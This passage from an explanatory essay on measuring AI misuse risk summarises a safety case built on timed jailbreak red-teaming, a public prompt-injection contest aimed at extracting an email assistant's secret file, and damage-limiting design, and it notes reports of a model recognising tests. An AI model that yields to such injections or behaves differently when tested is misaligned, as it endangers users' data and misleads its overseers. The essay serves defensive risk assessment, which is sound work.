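An owner still has to decide whether six hours, or six weeks, is long enough to deter attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide this for AI assistants that could help people cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one starts from the claim that the expected harm a hypothetical assistant adds is below some threshold, and breaks that claim into smaller ones that people can check.

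The attacker in the main example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained as time passes. Answers score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's).

Real users may lose their accounts if they keep trying, but banning the red-teamers would interrupt the test. The developer therefore tells the red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one. If each replacement takes two days and a red-teamer would have needed five replacements, the developer adds ten days. A separate team measures how long replacements take.

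The next step turns time into expected harm per year:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts to cause harm per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, so the integral is the average chance of success.

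Safeguards reduce this chance by making people spend time on jailbreaks. Let *u*(*t*) be the chance of success with an unguarded assistant and *g*(*t*) the chance with a guarded one. If a novice makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day, and getting them past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days, then

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose somebody completes one request a day with the unguarded assistant, and the guarded one adds two days to each request. This person makes as much progress in 90 days with the guarded assistant as in 30 days with the unguarded one. The table applies this calculation to three groups of novices, using invented numbers.

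| Time they will spend | Share of novices | Success without an assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 360 days | 10% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

With 20 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the unguarded assistant adds about $59 million of expected harm a year, and the guarded one about $15 million. If the threshold is $20 million, the developer can release only the guarded version.

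This estimate could become outdated as soon as somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release. Under their proposed rule, once the risk is forecast to cross the threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In their example simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the safeguards suddenly stop working, because novices need time to make use of the jailbreak. The one-month deadline and the simulation's settings are both illustrative.

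This approach's main strength is that it reasons from skilled attackers to less skilled ones. If well-paid specialists need 60 days to get past the safeguards, most novices will probably need at least as long. Fiu's owner would have to reason in the other direction, from casual attackers to experts, which is much harder to justify. But for experts, the safety case relies only on a separate judgement that the assistant wouldn't give them dangerous amounts of help.

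Clymer and colleagues say some of the model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can make each one cautious. For example, the model treats attempts as independent, although one published jailbreak can help everybody at once. It also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Taken literally, this means very strong safeguards would make novices less successful than if the assistant didn't exist, when in reality a frustrated novice could go back to textbooks.

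The uncertainty in the numbers is a bigger problem. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution could burden companies with false alarms. Google DeepMind also describes its estimates of harm from weapons-related misuse as "highly uncertain", because there is little historical data. If the average damage in the example were $1 billion instead of $100 million, the guarded assistant would add about $152 million a year and fail the test by a wide margin. The model is probably more useful for comparing safeguards, where *a* and *D* cancel out, than for showing that the risk is below a fixed amount.

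The safety case also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, and this assumption needs fresh evidence. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. But Mowshowitz reports from OpenAI's card that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A developer can therefore no longer rely on the 2025 argument alone, although this finding doesn't mean that the model fakes its refusals.

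The method also works only if harm develops slowly. A month's delay may be acceptable if a novice needs half a year to do damage, but an email assistant can leak a password in seconds. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks to future work.

### The claim the email contest supports

A claim about a failed attack should include who attacked, what access they had, how often they tried, when, what limit follows and what the test left out. For Irarrázaval's contest, it could read:

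In a contest that began in February 2026, over 2,000 senders sent more than 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 with about fifteen lines of protective instructions. Nobody obtained its secret file. Most senders were casual attackers who could use only email and got almost no replies. If the senders were independent, at most about 0.15% of similar senders would succeed against the same setup (95% upper limit). The result does not cover other models, or attackers who practise on a private copy, automate their attacks, use another channel or have later tools.

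The phrase "the same setup" is slightly generous, because the setup changed during the contest.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that "2,000 hackers couldn't break Claude Opus 4.6, so you can trust it with your passwords." Most of the 2,000 were casual senders, and they tested only one email assistant. The screen tests contradict the claim, since attackers broke the same model in most scenarios within 200 attempts, even with extra safeguards.

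Even if no serious hacker took part, the contest is strong evidence that casual senders succeed less than 1% of the time. If one casual sender in 100 could have succeeded, the chance of 2,000 independent failures would have been about two in a billion. If only 500 of the senders made a real and independent try, the chance would still have been less than 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of over 150 compared with a 1% success rate. The same failures are only weak evidence that the assistant resists experts, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.11.

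Irarrázaval learned a lot from about $500 worth of tokens. The results are reassuring for someone whose inbox attracts only clumsy attacks, but a company that has to worry about experts would be better off spending its money on a different kind of test.

### When to limit the damage instead

Sometimes no affordable test can make the limit low enough. Suppose an owner expects one expert campaign a year, would lose *L* if it succeeded, and will accept an average loss of *B* a year. After *n* independent expert campaigns have failed, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, so the expected loss could be as high as 3*L*/*n*. To bring this down to *B*, the owner needs

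*n* = 3*L*/*B*

If a successful attack would cost the owner $1,000,000 and the owner accepts an expected loss of $1,000 a year, the owner would need to see 3,000 failed campaigns. At six hours each and $100 an hour, these would cost $1.8 million, which is more than the loss itself, and there may not be 3,000 suitable experts. Automated attackers could run the campaigns more cheaply, but copies of one model would miss many of the same attacks.

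If the owner capped the possible loss at $5,000, for instance by limiting what the assistant can pay out in a year, fifteen failed campaigns would be enough, at a cost of $9,000. With a $1,000 cap, the owner could meet the target without the tests, because even if a break were certain, it would cost no more than that.

The decision should therefore rest on limiting the damage whenever 3*L*/*B* is far more than the number of relevant, independent tests the owner can run. The same applies when nobody can undo the harm, as when an assistant publishes medical records, because an acceptable average harm is little help to the person whose records are public. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance on prompt injection similarly recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation has limited effects.

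Such limits are often easier to check than a model's judgement. A spending cap can be a few lines of ordinary code, and it works regardless of the attacker's skill or resources. For Fiu, the simplest limit would have been to block the assistant's access to secrets.env. If a task required a password, a separate program could have logged in without showing it to the assistant. An attacker might still have misused the account while the assistant was logged in, so that program should also allow only the actions the task requires.
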